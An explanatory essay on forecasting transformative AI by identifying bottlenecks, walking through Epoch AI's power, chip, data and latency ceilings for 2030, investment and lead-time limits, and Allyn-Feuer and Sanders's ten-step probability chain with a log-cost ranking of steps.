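# How to Find the Likely Bottlenecks on the Path to Transformative AI

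## What a bottleneck exercise asks

A bottleneck exercise is a way of forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy. The forecaster lists the things AI progress depends on, such as chips, electricity, training data and new ideas, then estimates which of them is likely to hold progress back and by how much. The term comes from the neck of a bottle, which limits how fast liquid pours out, however wide the body is.

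The exercise breaks the vague question of when transformative AI will arrive into smaller questions that somebody can research. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) distrusted surveys that asked AI researchers for dates because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff, with little attempt to break the question down.

Strictly, a bottleneck is the input or step where easing the constraint would speed progress most for a given developer and target at a given time. Many essential inputs are not bottlenecks. For example, if a developer already has more electricity than its chips can use, another power plant will not improve its models.

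### The target decides what goes on the list

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky coined this usage at the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and added a more detailed definition that a system could meet in any of several ways. It could do everything human scientists do to develop another technology that then drives a transition on that scale. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or most of the world's wages in 2016. Or it could be an AI technology, such as one used in surveillance or weapons, that drives such a transition itself. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* stresses that the term implies an extremely large change, larger than people usually mean by "transformative technologies".

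For an essay contest, the same funder later gave a stricter definition: AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, took this to mean that such systems must be at work on a large scale by the deadline. On their reading, self-driving vehicles that put every human driver out of work would not be enough.

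These two targets need different lists. An AI scientist that works out one decisive technology could run in a few data centres, cost more per hour than a human scientist and leave the bench work to people. Algorithms, data and a very large computer might be all it needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's target requires much more: systems that learn faster than people do, running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker, cheap and capable robots, and enormous quantities of chips and power. It also requires that governments don't forbid it and that no war, pandemic or depression derails the work.

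The choice of target also affects the forecast date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the authors checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

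### The usual candidates

Data is the information a model learns from, including internet text, images, and computer-generated synthetic data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, estimates that training datasets grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The web grows far more slowly. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 analysis from a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030. Models may also lack the right kind of data in fields where examples are few and good work is hard to recognise.

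Algorithms are the methods that turn computing and data into a working model. Better algorithms reach the same performance with less of both, and sometimes let a model do something no earlier model could. The Safety Report notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of tests. Forecasters who list "algorithms" as a bottleneck can mean that these efficiency gains will slow down, or that some necessary ability requires an idea nobody has had yet. A good list includes these as separate bottlenecks.

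Hardware means the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, their memory, and the networks between them. In 2024 Epoch AI identified the bottlenecks as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins memory and processor. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. There is also a physical problem. Smaller transistors used to draw proportionately less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling, but this has ended, as *AI+HW 2035* (2026) points out. Developers now mostly add chips instead of waiting for faster ones, so they need more electricity.

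In practice, energy means electricity at the data centre. The developers of Llama 3.1 405B, a large 2024 model, trained it on 16,000 chips. At about 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that comes to 27 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 23,000 American households. Power also has a long lead time, the delay between deciding to expand an input and having more of it. Epoch AI allowed three to five years for a rapid expansion of gas or solar supply, and *AI+HW 2035* gives five to ten years for small nuclear reactors.

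These inputs multiply one another. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, call algorithmic innovation a "force multiplier" on computing and data. For training, the relation is roughly:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that it has grown about fourfold a year in the largest runs, and that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, a year. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of about elevenfold a year. The Safety Report has fivefold growth in compute and a two- to sixfold gain in efficiency, so effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year.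 That range comes entirely from the estimate of algorithmic efficiency, the hardest input to measure.

Increasing effective compute, along with the size of models and datasets, lowers a model's error at predicting text. The relationship is a power law: each doubling of the inputs cuts the error by a roughly constant fraction, a pattern researchers have found over a millionfold range. Developers can also get better answers by letting a trained model compute for longer on each problem, so chips and electricity matter both during and after training. But these findings don't establish what level of error corresponds to doing a lawyer's or an engineer's job. Sarma and colleagues call the link between such measurements and general intelligence unclear, and forecasting transformative AI requires some way of relating error to ability.

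### What lists tend to leave out

The most conspicuous omission is money. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis left out investment decisions. Shah and colleagues, who rely on it, acknowledge that developers may not spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that continued scaling requires, even if it is technically feasible. They still think the incentive is extraordinarily large, because wages and other pay make up over half of world output. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why developers might hesitate. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, a computing cluster belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, already cost nearly $10 billion. A thousandfold increase in compute would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn.

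Epoch AI estimates that the AI developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This is strong evidence that capital has not been in short supply so far, but weak evidence about whether investors will fund another tenfold increase, because they can change their minds quickly.

Skilled people are another common omission. *AI+HW 2035* describes American science and engineering talent as insufficient for current growth and warns that restrictive immigration policy could worsen the shortage. Even in a shortage, talent is the bottleneck only if extra engineers would speed progress more than extra chips would.

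Regulation can slow AI at several stages. A permit rule may delay a data centre, and a licensing rule may keep a finished system out of hospitals. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the odds of regulation to rise steeply as AI approaches human ability, because voters would fear for their jobs and governments would fear for their security. An analyst who extrapolates from today's rules would miss this rise.

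The evidence conflicts most on adoption. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which productivity gains from electric motors across American manufacturing lagged first adoption by two to four decades. Yet ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* describes the spread of AI as extraordinarily fast and says the expected roadblocks have not appeared. The ChatGPT figure counts users, who needed only to open an account, whereas the manufacturing research measures productivity gains, which came after owners had reorganised their factories. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* also argues that where services such as health care and education are hard to automate, they take up a growing share of income and slow overall growth.

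### Choices to make before listing anything

A forecaster has to choose a deadline as well as a target. If the deadline is 2030, a reactor that takes ten years to build is irrelevant. With a deadline of 2043, the forecaster has to consider the reactor, but also the wars and depressions on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list, because twenty years leaves time for them to happen.

It also matters whose progress is being assessed. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis is a good model because it specifies this as well as a target and a date. Its target was a single training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, by 2030. For power, it considered the best-resourced company in the United States. Epoch AI guessed that this company might hold 33% of the country's power capacity for AI data centres and devote 80% of its share to one run, which comes to 26% of the total. The whole American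 industry would have nearly four times as much power available. A training run of that size is measurable, but completing one would not show that the resulting model would transform the economy.

The last choice is which kinds of things to include on the list. Chips are an input, which developers can buy more of and analysts can count. The ability to learn a trade faster than a person does is a capability, which has no natural unit of measurement. Getting regulatory approval is a step in deployment, and it depends on decisions that people have not yet made. A list can include all three kinds if it labels each entry by kind, because a growth rate helps forecast the supply of chips but is almost no use for forecasting regulatory approval.

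### How lists go wrong

Overlap between steps distorts the arithmetic most. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that there will be enough chips and a 70% chance that there will be enough power, and multiplies them to get a joint chance of 49%. This is valid only if the two are independent, but the same investors pay for both, and a more efficient chip reduces the demand for power. If a single investment boom would deliver both or neither, the joint chance is close to 70%. A Stanford course page describes chips, memory, energy and the connections between them as a chain of dependencies in which the weakest part limits the whole. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid the error by treating chips and power as one step.

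Economists' formulas can lead to the same mistake. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2023) describes a "production function" for AI by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, in which progress depends on data, talent, compute, time, investment and past achievements. Critics object that such functions handle shared dependencies poorly. Investment pays for both compute and talent, and researchers use compute to test new algorithms. According to the Safety Report, AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, so a chip shortage would soon slow the development of algorithms too.

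Mixed levels are a milder fault. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report of 2025, reviews compute, investment, data, hardware and energy. As a set of trends to follow, that is sensible. As a list of separate obstacles it would count the same thing several times, because hardware and energy are what compute is made of and investment pays for them all. The report does go beyond physical supply: among the most credible causes of a break in the trend it names investor sentiment and tight regulation alongside shortages of chips or energy. (Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the subject, commissioned it, as Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* discloses.)

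Andersson Lipcsey offers a published classification with four classes of bottleneck to rapid adoption:

- Supply chain: raw materials, chips and logistics that cannot keep pace with exponential growth.
- Regulatory: the growing number of decisions about how to bring AI safely into the economy, including a possible choice to go slowly.
- Technological: limits on which tasks AI can automate, and technologies for expansion that do not yet exist.
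- Knowledge: too few innovations, and too little capacity to retrain people.

The list is a useful prompt, especially for forecasters who have considered chips but not regulators, but its categories overlap and leave gaps. Having too few innovations is hard to distinguish from lacking technologies that do not yet exist. Retraining workers has little in common with inventing things and belongs with deployment. Training data and investors' willingness to pay have no category of their own. A forecaster can fix most of this by keeping all entries at the same level of generality, merging those that would fail for the same reason, and noting what the list deliberately excludes.

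### Scarce now, scarce later, or merely unknown

People who argue about "the bottleneck" are often answering different questions. Someone with a budget to spend this year wants to know what is scarcest now. Chips are a reasonable answer, because demand for them exceeds supply in late 2026.

The scarcest input may change over time. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI judged that power would probably be the first constraint to limit training runs by 2030, followed by chip manufacturing. This could be true even if chips are in short supply today. It helps to ask early because a developer that waits until power runs short before ordering a power plant will wait several more years for it.

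In its third sense, a bottleneck is whatever the forecaster is least sure of, which need not be scarce. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 80% chance that human-level AI will need an amount of computing within four orders of magnitude, in either direction, of what the brain performs. That range spans a factor of a hundred million. Epoch AI's range for the chips available to one training run in 2030 spans a factor of twenty. On these numbers, uncertainty about how much computing is necessary is far larger than uncertainty about how much there will be, so counting chip factories more carefully would barely change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues use "cruxes" for questions like this, where different answers produce different dates. Their central example is whether scaling up present methods will suffice or whether AI needs fundamentally new ones. A forecaster deciding what to study next should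 look for cruxes and weigh them by how much an answer is expected to change the forecast, which is called their value of information.

Forecasters have built on this work with four main designs. In the first, they estimate the largest training run each physical input would allow by a given date if nothing else were scarce, then look for the input with the lowest limit. In the second, they break the path to transformative AI into necessary steps and multiply their conditional probabilities. In the third, they imagine that a single constraint has vanished and ask how much sooner transformative AI would arrive. In the fourth, they start from what AI systems still cannot do and map which missing capabilities depend on which others.

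## Estimating how far each physical input can grow

A forecaster needs a common unit to find the lowest limit, because gigawatts, silicon wafers and words of text are not directly comparable. This design uses FLOP and defines an input's ceiling as the largest training run that its supply would allow.

Epoch AI's August 2024 study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, is the model for this design. It starts from the trend in training compute, which was growing fourfold a year. The largest run so far had taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years at that rate gives 5 × 10^25 × 4^6, or about 2 × 10^29. Such a run would use more compute than GPT-4 by about the same factor that GPT-4 used more than GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text. Epoch AI then asked whether the run would be prevented by limits on electric power, chip manufacturing or training data, or by the "latency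 wall", a limit on how fast a run can go however many chips it uses.

### From gigawatts to FLOP

For power, the conversion is:

largest run = chips powered × operations per second × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI's reference chip was Nvidia's H100, the kind that trained Llama 3.1 405B, and it again assumed 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling. The H100 performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that Epoch AI expected developers to adopt. Epoch AI projected that by 2030 chips would do about four times as much work per watt and training runs would last 216 days, about three times as long as the 72 days that Llama 3.1 405B took.

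With 6 gigawatts of power and the 40% utilisation that the study uses elsewhere, the calculation goes as follows:

- Chips powered: 6 billion watts ÷ 1,700 watts ≈ 3.5 million.
- Operations per second for each: 2 × 10^15 × 4 = 8 × 10^15.
- Utilisation: 0.4.
- Duration: 216 days ≈ 1.9 × 10^7 seconds.

The product is about 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP, the size of the training run that the trend predicts for 2030. Epoch AI worked in the other direction, from the size of the run to the power it would need. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times the size of Llama's, but better chips (4×), 8-bit numbers (2×) and longer runs (3×) would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's 27 megawatts, or 6 gigawatts.

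One company would have that much power, but with little to spare. American data centres had roughly 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and at 15% growth a year they would have about 90 by 2030. Uses other than AI would need about 60, leaving 30 for AI. One company could devote 26% of that, or about 8 gigawatts, to one run.

The 30 gigawatts is the difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to both. If total capacity grew by 10% a year, it would reach only about 71 gigawatts and leave 11 for AI. At 30% a year it would pass 190 and leave more than 130. Epoch AI considered that whole span of growth rates achievable, which helps explain why its estimate for a single run stretches from 2 to 45 gigawatts, or from 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. (These are 80% ranges, as are the study's other ranges.)

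A single site could probably draw at most 1 to 5 gigawatts, so the larger figures require a developer to spread one run across several data centres. Even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, signals would take only about 110 milliseconds to synchronise the sites after each training step, which allows some 240 million steps in 300 days. Link capacity is a tighter limit than distance, at 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP, but adding fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

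The 45-gigawatt "ceiling" comes from Epoch AI's assumption that power would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts predicted, not from a physical limit. A developer could get power sooner by paying for its own gas plants, and by 2030 that power would cost about 40% as much as the chips it ran. Grid expansion is harder to speed up, because new transmission lines take about ten years and new plants have recently waited an average of five years for a connection.

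### Chips, data and the latency wall

The same formula works for chips, except that the number of chips depends on factory output instead of a power budget. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 16 million H100s working at 40% utilisation for six months. If one company can get about a fifth of the supply, the total supply has to be close to 100 million. Projected H100 shipments for 2024 were 1.5 to 2 million.

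Epoch AI therefore looked for the slowest stage of production. It found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory were scarcer than the capacity to print circuits onto silicon wafers. Making 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of the relevant wafer capacity at TSMC, the company that makes most of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI used expansion plans for packaging and memory to project that chip output would grow by 30% to 100% a year. That would give one training run the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s by 2030. The median estimate, 100 million, would be enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) relied on this work when it concluded that chip production was unlikely to stop the trend before 2030, "if investment is sustained".

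Data needs a different conversion. A token is a word or part of a word, and a parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. Under a widely used rule called Chinchilla scaling, developers get the most from their computing with about 20 tokens per parameter, so:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would support a training run of about 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Because the formula squares the number of tokens, doubling the data quadruples the largest possible run, and any error in the data estimate is squared too. Epoch AI was unsure how much images and video would add, since one image might be worth anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens of text, and its final range was 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. The top of that range is fifty times the bottom,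 so the estimates of the largest possible run differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

The data ceiling is the least reliable of the four, partly because the figure of 20 tokens per parameter is also open to dispute. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online forum post, cites evidence that sparse models, which use only part of their network for each token, need much more data. At the post's figure of 240 tokens per parameter, the same text would support a run only a twelfth as large. Epoch AI noted that sparsity could lower the data ceiling at least tenfold but set the problem aside because researchers understood it poorly. It also left out synthetic data, which might remove the limit altogether while roughly doubling the computing a run needs.

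The latency wall comes from the order in which training happens. A model learns from one batch of data at a time and adjusts its parameters before it starts the next batch. Within each batch, the calculation must pass through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra data in each batch teaches the model very little. So:

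minimum duration = time per layer × number of layers × number of batches

A model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 1.4 × 10^16 tokens in batches of 60 million tokens, needs about 233 million batches. With roughly 900 layers at 120 microseconds each, training takes about 290 days, even with unlimited chips. That run would use about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Communication is slower between servers than within one, and including this delay lowers the limit to about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI settled on a range of 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP, on the speculative assumption that larger models can use larger batches.

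This part of the study relies on *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), which distinguishes two versions of the limit. The first applies to training runs that use their chips efficiently. Developers willing to waste chips could go about nine times further before reaching the second, which is a hard limit.

### Finding the lowest ceiling

Epoch AI's four estimates for 2030, in a common unit, look like this:

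| Constraint | What one run could have | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency wall | At least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The ranges overlap, so any of the first three rows could turn out lowest, and a forecaster can't simply pick the row with the lowest estimate. Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a value for each uncertain quantity and computed the ceilings. It also linked quantities that would probably move together, such as the growth of power and the growth of chip production, which it gave a correlation of 0.5. If power and chips each had an even chance of allowing a given training run, a correlation of 0.5 between the two ceilings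 would raise the chance that both allow it from 25% to about 34%.

Epoch AI concluded that the 2 × 10^29 run would probably be feasible and that power would most likely limit larger runs. But the input with the lowest limit is not necessarily the hardest to expand. Epoch AI thought power might be easier to expand than chip production because many firms can build power plants, while very few can make advanced chips. It also cited the net 250 gigawatts of gas capacity that the United States added between 2000 and 2010.

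This design is useful because anyone who disputes an assumption can change one number and see how the result changes. One assumption is that the leading company would devote 80% of its capacity to one run. Epoch AI later described AI's power use as split about equally between training, experiments, and inference (running finished models). If the run got only a third of the company's capacity, it would have about 3.3 gigawatts instead of 8, and the power ceiling would fall to about 1.2 × 10^29.

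On a trend of fourfold growth a year, that amounts to a delay of about five months. Even a tenfold error in a ceiling shifts the date at which the trend would reach it by only about 20 months. Because growth is so fast, a forecaster with only a rough idea of the supply can still estimate fairly well when demand will reach it.

### Slow growth and slack

A forecaster who compares only growth rates can pick the wrong bottleneck. A Stanford calculator lists annual growth of 45% for chip production, 35% for network connections, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy. It labels energy "binding" because that figure is the lowest, and so limits growth in usable computing to 15% a year. According to its page, the calculator is a simplified teaching tool, not a forecasting model, and its factors are not really independent. Still, many people reason about bottlenecks the same way.

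One mistake is that the rates are in different units, with energy in watts and chip production in operations per second. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. If power grows by 15% and each watt does 40% more work, computing can grow by 61%, which is faster than the calculator's figure for chips.

The calculator also doesn't account for slack, the room for AI to grow by taking a larger share of supply. In the 2024 study, AI used only about 8% of the capacity of North American data centres. It could therefore grow tenfold by 2030 in a sector growing by 15% a year, mostly by taking the new capacity. A single training run could grow even more, from Llama's 27 megawatts to 8 gigawatts. That is an increase of about 300 times, or 2.6-fold a year, while total capacity barely more than doubles over the whole period.

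Slack runs out eventually, and a forecaster can estimate when:

years of slack = ln(largest possible share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(growth of use ÷ growth of supply)

Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* estimated that the largest training runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. That capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year, while the largest runs were growing 4- to 5-fold. If one run can use at most 26% of the total, as in the 2024 study, the largest runs would reach that limit in about three and a half years. From roughly 2029, they could grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips, unless they also became longer.

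Companies are using up their slack in the same way. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world tripled its own, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

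These estimates are tentative, but the gap in growth rates behind them hasn't closed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year, and the computing power of newly sold chips at half that rate.

### Lead times and money

Progress could slow well before any of these ceilings, while power and chips are still available in principle. One reason is that larger investments take longer to complete, according to Epoch AI's 2025 article on lead times. A company can rent $30 million of computing almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, a company may need a very large data centre and its own power plant, which take two to three years. At $300 billion, it may need a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Overall,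 each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year.

Longer lead times slow growth rather than just postponing it if investors insist on seeing results before they fund the next expansion. Epoch AI argued that they would, because a thousandfold expansion that failed would be ruinous. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that rate continued, it would reach a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Lengthening lead times would move the date to about 2035.

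Epoch AI allowed that the effect might be only half as large. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus cluster in 122 days, and investors might learn what they need to know from better tests of AI before a product is on sale. Later evidence suggests that developers have not been waiting for earlier investments to pay off. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 total. A gigawatt data centre still takes about two years to build, yet according to Epoch AI the size of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is possible only if work on the next record-breaking site starts before the last one has had time to pay off. Lead times do run to several years, but the feedback loop expected to turn them into a slowdown looks weak so far.

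The argument that money will limit growth is harder to dismiss. *Slowdown After 2028* puts growth in the computing power of training systems at about 3.55-fold a year. Chips give about 1.4 times more computing per dollar each year, and the rest comes from spending more. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and was due to cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At that pace it would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post treats $140 billion as borderline plausible and $770 billion as impossible unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending levels off, growth falls to 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

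The post and the 2024 study nearly agree about 2030. The post's $140 billion system of 2028 could train a model with about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, counted in 16-bit arithmetic. Switching to the study's 8-bit arithmetic doubles that, and two more years of cheaper chips double it again, so a new $140 billion system in 2030 could train a model with about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for such a run would cost around $200 billion. The post's forecast is mainly about the 2030s, when spending can no longer make up for the slow improvement of chips.

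One reader replied that flat spending would squeeze chip makers' profit margins and so make chips cheaper. That reader used chip production to estimate growth of 1.56-fold a year. The author answered that eliminating the avoidable margins would save less than three of the 22 years. Commercial success is a bigger threat to the argument, since the whole forecast depends on its absence. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That makes a $140 billion system much easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that spending can grow 2.35-fold a year for another decade.

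### What the 2025 report kept and changed

*AI in 2030* largely kept Epoch AI's main forecast that training computing would grow 4- to 5-fold a year and reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030. It again found no physical shortage that would clearly stop this growth. However, it relied less on estimated ceilings and more on trends, assuming that growth would continue unless there was an obvious reason for it to stop.

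The forecast for the length of training runs changed most. In 2024 Epoch AI expected runs to become three times longer. A year later it thought they might have levelled off, with the leading models reportedly training for about two months. Long runs are risky because a rival that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI treats this risk as an opportunity cost when it estimates the longest sensible run.

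Shorter runs need more power to reach the same total compute. Epoch AI raised its estimate of the power drawn by the largest runs of 2030 to about 10 gigawatts, from 6 in the earlier study. With the 2024 figures for chips and utilisation, the power formula gives almost exactly 10^29 FLOP for 10 gigawatts over 60 days. If runs last only 60 days, the 8 gigawatts expected for the best-supplied company would allow about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, well short of the 2 × 10^29 in the original conclusion.

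Synthetic data, previously a minor part of the analysis, became central to it. Developers had begun training models to reason by having them attempt problems with checkable answers, and these attempts could yield trillions of tokens from a small set of human-written problems. Epoch AI concluded that public human-written text might run out before 2027, but that data as a whole probably would not stop the trend. Investment, which the 2024 study had not covered, became the largest uncertainty.

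### What a ceiling leaves open

Forecasters can estimate how large a training run could be without knowing whether the resulting model would transform the economy. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI says it is unclear how much more scaling general intelligence would take, or whether scaling would be enough without new algorithms. The method also can't predict new techniques. For example, before late 2024, letting a model compute for longer on each question was an inefficient way to get better answers. Developers then made it far more effective using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, and scores on several tests jumped.

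Defenders of the design reply that it gives a minimum for what AI will be able to do. Once AI starts improving at a task as computing increases, it usually keeps improving, so a forecaster can list the tasks where this is already happening and ask what the world would look like if AI mastered them. Epoch AI used this reasoning to predict that by 2030 AI would at least be able to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language. Shah and colleagues go further and expect more computing, more data and better algorithms to keep producing meaningful gains in ability.

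The reply is valid but limited. The link between computing and ability is strongest when one developer enlarges the same kind of model. It is weaker across many developers. On GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, differences in the computing used for training account for only about 45% of the variation in scores. A minimum also doesn't help forecasters date transformative AI unless they estimate how much computing would be enough. Researchers have tried to derive that amount from the human brain and from evolution, but Epoch AI calls the results highly variable.

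## Multiplying the probabilities of necessary steps

A second design assigns probabilities to conditions that a ceiling does not cover, such as whether the resulting model would be good enough and whether anyone could afford to use it. The forecaster lists the events that must all happen before transformative AI arrives, estimates how likely each one is, and multiplies the estimates.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this method to estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. They used the contest's strict definition of "transformative", which requires AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They point out that two remarkable achievements would fall short of it: a superhuman system that costs too much to employ, and a cheap system that does some jobs well and others badly. Sanders, who works at OpenAI, thinks AGI by 2043 is far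 more likely than transformative AGI by 2043.

### Ten steps and their product

The arithmetic relies on the chain rule of probability. For three steps, it is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The second factor is a conditional probability, the chance of B in a world where A has happened. The steps don't have to be independent, because the conditional probabilities account for any connection between them. But for each step, the forecaster has to properly imagine a world where the earlier steps have happened.

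These are the authors' ten steps, with the product after each one:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Get running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
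| Massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| Avoid derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five steps alone bring the product down to about 1%, so the authors would consider transformative AGI by 2043 very unlikely even if nothing could derail the work.

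Some steps are easy to misread, such as the 70% for war in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. Sanders explained in the paper's forum discussion that this is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of peace. He expects most wars would not delay it that long. The figure depends on how much time is left. If developers could reach the target by 2033, they would have ten years to recover from a war, but the authors think that success, if it comes, will probably come near the deadline.

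The learning step concerns feedback from the physical world. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games such as Go by playing against itself, could practise quickly because a computer can simulate the game exactly and work out who won. For self-driving cars, simulations are imperfect, and finding out which actions cause collisions takes real vehicles and human supervisors. Sanders argued that many jobs are more like driving than Go, so running thousands of copies of a system at once would help less than it seems. If AGI arrived in 2038, only a few years would be left to train it for nearly every human task.

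### Which step costs the most

The chain also ranks bottlenecks. Probabilities multiply, but their logarithms add, so a forecaster can convert each step to a logarithm and see how much it contributes to the total:

cost of a step = −log₂(probability)

In base 2, a step's negative log probability is the number of times the step halves the forecast. A step with a 50% probability halves it once, and a step with a 25% probability halves it twice. The ten steps together halve it 7.97 times, which reduces it from 100% to about 0.4%.

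Running cost accounts for 2.64 halvings, or 33% of the total. Faster learning accounts for 17%, chips and power for 14%, algorithms and robots for 9% each, and regulation and war for about 6% each. The other three steps together account for less than 5%. If running costs were certain to fall far enough, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. Ruling out depressions would leave it at about 0.4%.

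This ranking is useful, but it depends partly on how the forecaster writes the list. Each of the five derailment steps looks minor, but together they make up 18% of the total, more than any other step except running cost. The order of the steps also affects the ranking. If one investment boom would deliver both chips and power or neither, whichever comes first on the list lowers the probability, and the other doesn't lower it any further. The product is the same in either order, but the apparent bottleneck changes. Forecasters can guard against this by trying more than one order and grouping steps that share a cause.

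### How the running-cost step works

The 16% starts from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. In the forum discussion, a critic whom Sanders addresses as Paul interpreted this estimate as about 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. An H100 chip at 40% utilisation performs about 8 × 10^14, so matching the higher figure would take about 1.25 million chips. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, one artificial worker would cost $2.5 million an hour, or 100,000 times the $25 target. According to the paper, hardware and software combined must improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

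The 16% also reflects the wide 80% range that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give for the computing AI will need, which extends four orders of magnitude either side of the brain's. How much this helps depends on how cheap chips become. The following figures are a rough reconstruction, not the paper's own calculation, and treat that range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If cheaper chips supply two of the five orders of magnitude, AI has to run on a thousandth of the brain's computing, and the chance that it can is about 17%. If chips supply three, it has to run on a hundredth, and the chance rises to 26%.

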